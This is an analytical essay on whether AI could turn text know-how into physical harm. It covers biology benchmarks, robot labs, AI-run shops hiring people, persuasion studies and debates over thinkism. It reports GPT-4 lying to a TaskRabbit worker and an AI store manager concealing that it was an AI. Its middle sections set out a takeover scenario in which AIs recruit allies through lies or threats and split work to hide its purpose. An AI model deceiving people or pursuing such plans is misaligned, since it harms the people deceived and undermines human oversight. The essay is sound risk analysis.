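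Newer tests have similar limits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a text-only part of the virology test. The version it uses has 279 questions, and the text-only part omits the 172 that require images. Experts scored 21 per cent on this part. The report also covers the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected. The human scores come from experts who answered only questions in their own areas, so the people and the models did not answer exactly the same questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology tests no longer distinguish well between models, but that recent models have improved most on the difficult ones.

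A model can score well on written tests even though experiments that rely on its advice fail. In a written test, an expert has already noticed the problem, picked out the details that matter and described them in the right terms. A beginner may not realise that a change in the look of a flask is a bad sign, and so never mention it to the model. If the model's answer is wrong, a specialist will often see that it makes no sense, but a beginner may spend a week acting on it. Even when the answer is correct, the beginner may make mistakes in carrying it out.

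Hong and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the participants were not good enough at using the models. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 per cent never sent a picture, even though many of their problems must have been visible. Practice might help, but the trial provides little evidence that it would. People who used the models more, or sent more pictures, were not clearly more likely to succeed at the cell-growing task. Struggling participants may have asked for more help, though, which would hide a benefit from using the models more.

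### When skilled staff or robots carry out the instructions

Specialists avoid many of the beginners' problems, and several projects have had specialists or automated equipment carry out a model's proposals. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes that made a standard method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Scientists at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, did the experiments and gave the model the results.

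In OpenAI's next project, machines did most of the bench work. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robot arms move samples between instruments. The aim was to make a standard test protein more cheaply, using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Ginkgo and OpenAI staff chose the problem, the goal and the limits on what GPT-5 could try. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and the robots made and measured them. After six rounds and more than 36,000 experiments, the protein cost $422 a gram, compared with $698 in the best result another laboratory had reported.

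It is unclear how much of that 40 per cent saving is due to GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when the model gained data-analysis tools and access to the internet, where it could read the other laboratory's paper. Ginkgo's staff also improved two of the ingredients at the same time. Still, the result counts against the strongest doubts about written recipes, because GPT-5's designs produced protein even though the model had never handled a test tube. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told a reporter that beforehand nobody knew whether the designs would produce any protein at all (Yellowstone Public Radio, *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, 2026).

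Credit was also in dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude started from years of other people's laboratory work. It may have added something valuable, but the case can't show that a model could do without such laboratory results.

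A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to chosen targets. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), the designs worked for 14 of 15 targets in laboratory tests. This is evidence that a model can decide what to make, but little evidence of whether it can guide an inexperienced person's hands, because the model contributed the design.

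These successes are not yet typical of ordinary laboratories. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a survey from spring 2026 in which only 1 per cent of 300 industry leaders saw AI delivering value at the bench, compared with 54 per cent for regulatory paperwork. But access is getting easier. In March, Ginkgo opened a service that lets customers describe an experiment in plain language, get a price immediately and have robots run the experiment.

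### What automated laboratories still lack

A robot laboratory follows instructions more exactly than a beginner, but it doesn't compensate for bad ones the way an experienced technician does. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the main weakness of "self-driving laboratories", where software chooses the experiments and machines perform them. The language model's plans are based on text and may include physically unsound steps, such as stirring so fast that the liquid splashes out.

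The division of work then makes the mistake hard to correct. The part of the system that plans can't detect the spill, and the part that moves the equipment can't determine how to respond, so a person usually has to step in. The system can use feedback to correct errors between experiments, when the results come back, but not while an experiment is running. Chen and colleagues add that these laboratories learn which settings to try but don't get better with practice at physical tasks such as titration, a routine measurement with drops of liquid.

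Their alternative gives the planner cameras, a memory of earlier experiments and a two-armed robot whose movements come from human demonstrations. Ordinary software controls the instruments that accept commands, and another program operates the rest by reading their screens and clicking. They tested the system on an electrical treatment that breaks down a red dye in water. The system could vary the acidity, voltage, air supply, stirring and salt, which gave more than 200 million possible combinations.

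It first tried five combinations spread across the range. After that, a statistical method called Bayesian optimisation chose each new one by estimating which settings were likely to do well and which were still uncertain. The score was transmittance, the share of light that passes through the treated water. Chen and colleagues converted it into absorbance, which is proportional to the amount of dye left:

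absorbance = −log₁₀(transmittance)

Absorbance fell from 0.086 at the starting transmittance of 82 per cent to 0.001 at the final 99.7 per cent, so about 98.5 per cent of the remaining dye had gone. The 15 rounds took around 45 hours without human intervention, and Chen and colleagues estimate that two researchers would have needed about 30 days.

More than half of the improvement came in the last round. Transmittance stayed between 86 and 88 per cent from the sixth round to the thirteenth, reached 89 in the fourteenth and then jumped to 99.7 in the last. That result needs repeating, because a lucky batch or a faulty measurement could produce the same jump. Chen and colleagues credit the robot's careful handling, but this is a guess, because they leave comparisons with other optimisation methods for future work.

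The demonstration also did not remove the weakness they complain about most. The arms could find and move a rack of electrodes from three different starting positions, which is useful in a real laboratory. But the arms had learned this from people beforehand, and only the choice of settings improved over the 15 rounds. The test therefore shows a machine carrying out a long series of experiments by itself while relying on human physical experience from the start.

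Feedback between experiments helps only if the model uses it, and researchers have disagreed about whether language models do. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly chose which genes to examine next. Every model did worse when the researchers hid the outcomes of earlier choices, so the models must have been learning from them. A program the researchers had trained specifically to learn from such results did better still. Earlier, Gupta and colleagues had found that feedback made little difference to several models' performance, while Wainrib and colleagues had found that sufficiently capable models benefited a great deal. The ability to use feedback may therefore depend on the model, and testers should check it each time.

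### Know-how in weapons programmes

Long before chatbots, historians and sociologists used weapons programmes to argue that documents alone are not enough to pass on a skill. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of the bomb and interviews with its designers to argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement passed from one generation of designers to the next. If design stopped and nobody trained successors, they argued, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and anyone who tried again later would have to partly reinvent them, even with the old documents.

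According to a story in The Independent, when the physicist Edward Teller was about to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos in 1943, his colleague Eugene Wigner advised him not to, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists thought the hard part was getting enough uranium or plutonium. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

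Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a related argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), using interviews with scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes. In her account, success depended on teams whose members learned from each other over years, and secrecy hindered the work by separating people who needed to talk to each other.

This history is a good reason to distrust plans that look complete on paper, but it is weaker evidence about how long tacit knowledge takes to acquire. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies about the American design and did not test a copy until 1949, but it also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium. A state programme also aims for a reliable weapon that soldiers can store and use, which is harder than making something dangerous once.

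SecureBio's scientists go further in their reply, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that nobody has documented. They believe the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills.

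The trial partly supports them. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, yet more than half of the people who had only the web managed it. But only about 7 per cent of the same group completed all three tasks, so basic skills may be much harder to combine than to learn one at a time. Jia and colleagues also point to the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering living things. This evidence is less persuasive because those students usually have teachers and a working laboratory.

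The historical argument also assumed that advice from a distance arrives on paper. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's description of explicit knowledge as the kind that can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means". A model that looks at a photograph of someone's bench and answers their next question is also impersonal, but it can respond to that person's particular mistake, as a mentor would. Much laboratory know-how is visual, such as what healthy cells look like, and a camera should convey it fairly well. A camera won't convey the feel of a plunger or a stiff joint, though a beginner may be able to practise that alone once somebody has explained what to aim for.

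Nobody has measured how much live coaching of this kind helps. In the trial, participants chose when to send a picture, and could do so only if they suspected a problem. A better test would have a camera over every bench and a model that alerts the participant when it detects a mistake. If beginners with that help still failed far more often than people with a human teacher watching the same video, the missing knowledge would probably be the kind that video cannot convey.

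## Getting people to do the physical work

In Active Site's trial, the organisers recruited the beginners, equipped the laboratory and told everyone what to produce. An AI acting alone would have to arrange all of this remotely. People who reply to the objection usually assume that it could, since people hire strangers over the internet every day.

### Skilled people on another planet

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, sets out this reply in detail. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, left aside why AIs might attack humanity and asked whether they could win if they did.

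He starts with an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and that is no cleverer than people are. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained it could run a great many copies. Karnofsky borrows rough figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy then needs 10¹⁴ a second:

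10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work

The computers that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year, which Karnofsky compares to 5 or 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could make money from research or trading and use it to rent more computers. They could recruit human allies with pay, promises, lies or threats, and the allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names. Once the AIs had a place where no one could switch them off, they could build factories, robots and weapons until they could overpower everyone else.

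Karnofsky responds to the objection that AIs have no bodies by saying that they could use allies and remotely operated machines. He argues that we should worry if a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, so we should also worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

The comparison works well as an argument about access, but the skilled humans on the other planet grew up with bodies. Their engineers have stripped threads and ruined castings, so they would know what to ask a mechanic they had hired on Earth. The comparison would match the objection only if these people had learned everything from our libraries and never touched anything, and it is much less obvious how dangerous they would be then. The AI's starting abilities rest on the same hidden assumption, because a remote worker who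 can supervise a building site by telephone usually learned how on building sites.

The numbers are also uncertain. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ calculations would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of what the world produces in a year, so computing would have to become much cheaper first. This matters less because Karnofsky also considers a world with only a few AIs, where one that escaped could rent computers and copy itself.

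A more serious problem is that remote work has to turn into physical goods. New machines need prototypes, factories and tests, and most of this happens only as fast as the people and suppliers involved can work. Hundreds of millions of new workers would also be hard to organise, even if some of them managed the others. But rivalry between governments could make this easier for the AIs. A country that feared losing a race might build guarded sites for its AIs, with their own power supply, and staff them with loyal people, so the AIs wouldn't have to recruit anyone to do the physical work.

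### Hiring strangers

A client who never visits the site has to find workers, give them a reason to act, tell them what to do, check the result and replace anyone who fails or refuses. Of these tasks, finding workers takes the least physical knowledge. The AI needs to know which trade a job belongs to and which questions a competent tradesperson should be able to answer, and both are well covered in writing.

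The best-known example is from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. During tests by the team that later became METR, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve one of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

The model came up with the lie itself, but researchers helped it with much of the rest. They had suggested TaskRabbit, and one of them acted as its web browser, carrying out the commands it typed and describing the pages to it. The worker only had to look at a screen, so the episode is evidence about deception but not much about directing physical work.

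Since then, people have set up marketplaces for this purpose. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise errands and pay people to do them, and it quickly claimed tens of thousands of sign-ups. A *Wired* reporter who offered his services there found that much of the work was publicity for AI start-ups. Sign-ups measure how many people would take such a job, not whether an agent can describe one well enough for a stranger to finish it.

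Better evidence comes from a shop in San Francisco. In the spring of 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the butter-delivery test, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a payment card and the task of running a profitable shop. Luna uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two. It also found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions over the phone and paid them when they finished, and hired a contractor to build furniture and put up shelves.

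People completed these jobs, but the workers supplied nearly all the skill. A painter needs to be told little more than which walls to paint and what colour. Luna also had a company behind it. Andon Labs signed the lease and, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg, obtained the permits. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop staff are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. An AI without such a backer would have to persuade a landlord and a bank to deal with it, or find a person to sign on its behalf.

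Errors also led Luna to try to hire somebody in Afghanistan, according to the OECD's incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), though the entry's summary is AI-generated.

### Giving people a reason

People do ordinary work for an AI because they are paid. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), drawing on a New York Times report, puts the clerks' pay at $22 to $24 an hour, without health insurance. One of the two clerks told Moneywise that he had been wary because of AI job scams, but he took the job. bzh.life reports that Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see its face, Luna replied that it had no face.

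Persuasion matters more when the AI has no money or the job is one people would not normally do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest test of AI persuasion so far, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Many of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

In most of the experiments, people in Britain rated how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Their partner was an AI or a person, and nobody told them which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters had weeks to prepare and could win cash prizes. They shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems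 shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Much of this advantage came from speed and length. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI talking to a builder on the phone would therefore lose much of its advantage, although it might still argue as well as a champion debater.

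In the final experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Giving away part of a small bonus is a much smaller commitment than spending a weekend on a stranger's project. The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and its effect on donations had disappeared. Nobody has tested whether regular conversations, which an AI employer would have with its workers, would sustain the effects. The results make it likely that an AI could persuade many people to do a brief favour, but they are weak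 evidence about whether it could keep a team working together for a year.

Physical knowledge helps an AI judge workers' objections. If an electrician refuses to connect a machine, saying the supply can't take the load, the AI has to work out whether he is right, wants more money or has misunderstood the job. If he is right and the AI persuades him to connect it anyway, the cable will overheat.

### Telling them what to do

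In an early test of running a business, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending machine at Anthropic's office in 2025. Its instructions, quoted in *Project Vend* (Willison, 2025), were to make a profit by stocking popular products bought from wholesalers. The agent, called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the machine.

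Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. It once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An agent that loses track of whether it has a body cannot plan who will make its deliveries. The episode lasted about a day, and Anthropic did not fully understand what had set it off, so it is weak evidence about embodiment.

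Andon Labs' café in Stockholm gives clearer examples of bad instructions. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, orders the supplies, and people make the coffee. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes to use in fresh sandwiches.

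A language model is trained on plenty of text about exploding eggs and would probably have given the right answer if asked. Mona had the knowledge in some form but did not use it when placing the order, much like the models with "Potemkin understanding". Someone who had worked one morning in that kitchen would have pictured cracking an egg there and noticed there was nowhere to fry it. The baristas caught the mistake because they knew what the food was for and could point out the problem at no risk to themselves.

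According to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, a short item on a news aggregator, Mona also applied to the police for outdoor seating with an invented sketch of a street it had never seen. A photograph from one of the baristas would have solved the problem, but Mona had to realise that it lacked the information before it could ask for one.

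A separate difficulty is that people without training may not be able to follow technical instructions. With skilled workers, an AI can specify the result and leave out most of the method, so it needs less physical knowledge. It still has to choose a sensible result, because skilled workers may build what it specifies even if the specification is wrong.

### Checking work from a distance

A homeowner can hire a builder without knowing how to build. She can see whether the roof leaks, and she relies on inspectors, guarantees, reviews and the threat of going to court for what she can't judge herself. An AI could use most of these too. It could also make payment depend on a measurement, such as whether a pipe holds its pressure overnight, which it could judge without hands-on experience of plumbing.

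Work that disappears from view is harder to check. Steel bars give a concrete beam much of its strength, but once the concrete has set, a photograph can't show whether they are there. A client who knows this will ask for photographs before the pour. Those can be old or show a different beam, so the client may also send a second person to count the bars. The AI could learn from textbooks that the bars need checking before the pour. But every trade has its own list of faults that later work covers up, and nobody has written down all the shortcuts a particular crew might take on a particular day.

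The AI then has to interpret what it receives. Luna can watch the shop through security cameras and ask staff for pictures. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. Anyone in the shop could have checked by nudging it with a foot, but Luna had only the picture. It also evidently did not keep or use the correction.

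The clerk calls Luna a "decent manager", but he ignores some of its requests to check things in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. In the interview that Slashdot quotes, he said he felt almost as if he ran the shop himself and the AI just kept a checklist. This makes the shop weaker evidence for remote management than its publicity implies, just as a skilled technician can make a poor protocol look good. Luna depends on the clerk to decide which instructions to follow, and has no reliable way to tell when he has judged badly.

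People can also talk an AI into accepting less than it should. After the test at Anthropic, Andon Labs set up a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, where reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. A builder might similarly try to persuade an AI client to accept an unfinished wall. Physical knowledge gives the client some protection, because it helps the client recognise an excuse that can't be true.

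An AI with money could reduce the risk by hiring several people to check the same thing. For example, it could pay two surveyors who don't know each other to measure the same wall, and investigate if their figures differ. This works best when there is something definite to measure. If both surveyors report that the wall "looks fine", they may just have made the same assumption.

### Replacing people and covering the costs

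An AI can replace a worker as easily as it hired the original one, as long as it notices that it needs to. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee for the first time, a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

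Lateness is easy to recognise from a list of times. When physical work goes wrong, the AI would also have to decide whether the worker was at fault. If paint peels off a wall, the painter may have skipped the preparation, or the wall may be damp, and then the next painter's work will peel too. A client who can't tell the difference may replace several good painters. Each replacement also lacks whatever the previous worker learned on the job and never reported.

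Luna has also lost trade through mistakes in managing people. It once failed to schedule any staff, and the shop closed for three days. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees checked for themselves.

After about five months, the shop had a little over $60,000 of its original $100,000 left. It had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid Anthropic for the use of Claude. The real loss is probably larger than the $40,000 fall in the budget. If the sales money went back into the budget, the shop had spent about $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month and the bill for Claude account for $57,500 of that, which leaves almost nothing for wages, stock and building work, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some costs separately. The café was struggling too. Daily Sabah's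 *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

Small shops often lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs set these up as experiments. Much of what went wrong was commercial, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. The losses therefore don't show that an AI can't direct physical work. But the agents running these shops in 2026 did fall short of Karnofsky's starting assumption, since a capable person could run a small shop remotely without forgetting to staff it. Stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 were available by the autumn, and a better model might do much better with the same shop.

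### When people understand the purpose

The painters had no reason to refuse, but a catastrophic plan would need people to do work they would refuse if they knew its purpose, and some would try to stop it. People can block an AI even in software, where it can do the work itself. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, a maintainer rejected malicious code from an AI agent.

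Karnofsky's argument doesn't require most people to cooperate. A few allies might be enough, and history suggests that an AI could find some. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had trained scientists who knew what they were making. But those scientists had lived for years in a close community around a leader they revered. An AI may have much less influence over strangers it has met by text, particularly if its persuasive effects fade as they did in the British experiments.

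Asking openly would also attract attention. If one person in 1,000 would knowingly help and one in 50 would report the request, the AI would prompt about 20 reports for each ally it gained. Both figures are invented, but the plan is at risk whenever far more people report it than join. Offering more money doesn't necessarily help, since a large sum for an odd job is suspicious. Threats carry the same risk, because frightened people sometimes go to the police.

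The alternative is to divide the work into parts that look harmless, so that nobody sees a reason to refuse. Governments have done this on a huge scale. Most of the people who worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee during the Second World War did not know that they were helping to make uranium for a bomb until the news of Hiroshima. They kept working because the pay was good and the country was at war. Their ignorance lasted for years, which is evidence that people can cooperate for a long time if the purpose stays hidden. However, nobody found their employer's secrecy strange, and the people who designed the process knew exactly what it was for.

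Secrecy also makes people worse at their jobs. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young technicians at Los Alamos, who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the project, they solved nine in three months and invented better methods on their own. Feynman may have embellished the story, and the technicians were also gaining practice, but the effect is plausible because people who know what a job is for can spot mistakes in the instructions.

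An AI that hid its purpose would lose much of this help. The baristas could tell Mona about the eggs because they knew the café was supposed to serve breakfast. A machinist who receives a drawing of a valve, but isn't told what will flow through it, will make the valve as drawn. If he knew it would carry hot gas, he might point out that the rubber seal would melt. If the work is divided so that no person sees all of it, only the AI, which has never handled a valve, could notice that the seal is wrong.

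## Working out what only experiments can settle

The manufacturer's data sheet gives the temperature at which an ordinary rubber seal softens, so an AI that thought to check the valve could look it up. If the seal were made of a new compound, someone would have to heat a sample to find out. The claim about discovery by experiment is that no amount of thought can replace such measurements, so even a very intelligent AI would have to wait for them.

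### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kelly set out the argument in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium, in response to people who expected a smarter-than-human AI to transform the world within days. In the version he quotes, the AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, orders some proteins by email, and two days later has a device that can build more advanced machines. Yudkowsky's scenario with the beaker is very similar. Kelly accepts that people will probably build such an AI, but expects little to happen the next day.

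His argument has three premises. For some questions, such as how cells age, nobody has enough of the right data. Only experiments can supply that data, because reasoning about an experiment doesn't reveal its result. And many experiments take as long as the process they study, because an observer's intelligence doesn't change the speed of, say, a cell's metabolism. So an AI would have to wait months or years for some of its answers.

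Kelly (2017) argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that if an AI did its experiments in simulation, the simulation could run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Researchers would have to compare the simulation with the real thing to find out whether the omission matters, and that comparison takes real time. Kelly grants that simulations help researchers choose what to try, that AI will speed up discovery considerably, and that he could be wrong.

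But a simulation can often leave things out without harm. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without simulating Earth's weather, and the racing drone learned most of its skill in a simplified simulator. Kelly's point about simulation limits an AI only when the missing details affect the result and nobody knows which ones do.

He also underrates how much can be learned from reading. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, noticed that some papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. He suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing any experiments. Doctors still had to run a trial to test the idea, and one published in 1989 partly supported it.

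Nintil calls Kelly's argument a good one, but replies that an AI could earn money online, lease a laboratory and hire staff to do the research. Nintil thus accepts all three premises and disputes only Kelly's conclusion that readers can relax. Nintil is right to dispute it, because a discovery that takes three years can be just as dangerous as one that takes three days. Kelly's argument is much stronger against a sudden catastrophe than against a slow one.

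### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a parable set in a world where geniuses are common. The stars begin to flicker, sending one binary digit (bit) per second. After about a month and a half, people have a picture of about four million bits. Ten years later a second picture starts to arrive, and others follow. Mathematicians and physicists work out that the pictures show objects moving in a five-dimensional universe and infer many of its laws.

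The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim, and they are running humanity as a simulation. Over half a billion years, which last three days for the senders, people learn the senders' psychology, get onto their internet and read their physics papers. The humans then trick a sender into mixing vials that arrive by post, and the contents assemble into tiny machines.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in what he saw. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence", one that revises its probabilities perfectly in the light of evidence, would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third webcam frame of a falling apple.

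He assumes that the laws of physics are short. A commenter in a later discussion says he estimated their length at about 500 bits. He also relies on the mathematical limit that one can't expect a single bit of evidence to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. So 500 ideally informative bits could pick out the right laws, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. Human scientists learn far less from each bit than this limit allows.

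A story can't show that any of this would work, and some of its details support Kelly. A whole civilisation analyses the first picture for ten years and is left with two theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture eliminate one of them, and the third picture forces a major change to the other. When readers of Yudkowsky's work cited a real program that had rediscovered physical laws from data, he agreed in *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* that it did not support his claim. He called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" because the programmers had told the program what kind of law to look for.

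In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames of the apple's fall, such as that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple is speeding up. But later frames mostly repeat the earlier ones, and none of them shows that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze on each apple. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move just over a billionth of a metre. (titotal gives about a tenth of this distance because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.)

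Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal concludes that discovering a law requires separating its effect from everything else, usually with purpose-built equipment. The post deliberately misleads the reader with pictures of an apple and some grass. Both are computer graphics, and the code behind them includes neither Newton's law of gravitation nor general relativity. A superintelligence that deduced either theory from these pictures would be wrong about the world that produced them.

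Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps as a less likely theory than Newton's, while titotal takes him to mean that it would have good reason to believe general relativity. The weaker claim is easier to defend. One of titotal's rival explanations is that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, and Einstein started from the similar idea that someone in a closed room can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. But engineers can't rely on a theory in a design just because it is under consideration.

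Kelly and titotal still disagree with Yudkowsky about the main obstacle. They think the necessary data often don't exist, while he thinks people make poor use of the data they have. Both can be true, and Yudkowsky accepts in the same essay that people can't learn anything about a quantity from data that don't correlate with it.

### Where calculation gives out

An AI with internet access can look up the laws of physics, so it does not need to deduce them from an apple. In a follow-up essay, titotal explains why knowing the laws is often not enough. The main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED, among other things.

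In principle, a single equation gives the answer. But every electron affects every other, so an exact calculation has to cover every combination of positions the electrons could occupy. If a program divides space into 10 steps in each direction, one electron has 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, possible positions. Two electrons have a million combinations. The 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The computer would need to store a number for each combination before it could start calculating.

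Physicists therefore use approximations. titotal compares a faster one, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, with a more accurate one, whose computing time grows with the fourth power. The times are illustrative and assume a computer with 128 processor cores.

| Electrons | Cheap method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
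| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

With the more accurate method, a computer a thousand times as powerful could handle only about 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time. Even this kind of method missed the measured band gaps of three simple materials, including diamond, by 7 to 11 per cent in the 2006 results that titotal cites.

Better approximations would help more than faster computers, and nobody knows how good approximations can get. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft used machine learning to improve the kind of method that needs less computation. The improved method calculated the energy that holds small molecules together about as accurately as experiments measure it. An AI might find further improvements of this sort, so today's errors should not be treated as a permanent limit.

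Sensitivity to starting conditions is a different obstacle. Suppose any error in a billiard ball's predicted position grows tenfold with each collision. If the first measurement is off by a thousandth of a millimetre, the prediction will be off by 10 centimetres after five collisions. Measuring the position a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by only three collisions. An experiment doesn't help much either, because the next shot will start from a slightly different position. In practice, the solution is to keep watching the ball and correcting the prediction, as in closed-loop control.

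The remaining obstacle is that perhaps nobody has measured the particular object. titotal points out that a perfect solution of the equations for pure silicon would not give the exact band gap of a given lump, because that depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure. titotal also imagines an AI that has to guess a password after chatting for a week with the person who set it. If the password is the name of that person's first cat, a name that a stranger chose twenty years ago, the conversation contains almost no information about it. Similarly, a builder has to drill a hole to find out how firm the ground is under a new house.

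### Predicting how proteins fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Predicting them had once looked like too large a calculation, because even if each of 100 links could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

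AlphaFold learned to predict the folded shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, and from the sequences of related proteins. If two distant parts of a protein chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they are probably touching in the folded protein. AlphaFold could use patterns like this instead of trying every shape or tracking every atom, so a result can sometimes be predicted even when an exact calculation would take too long. But AlphaFold depended on a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971, and most of the questions in a physical plan have no similar archive.

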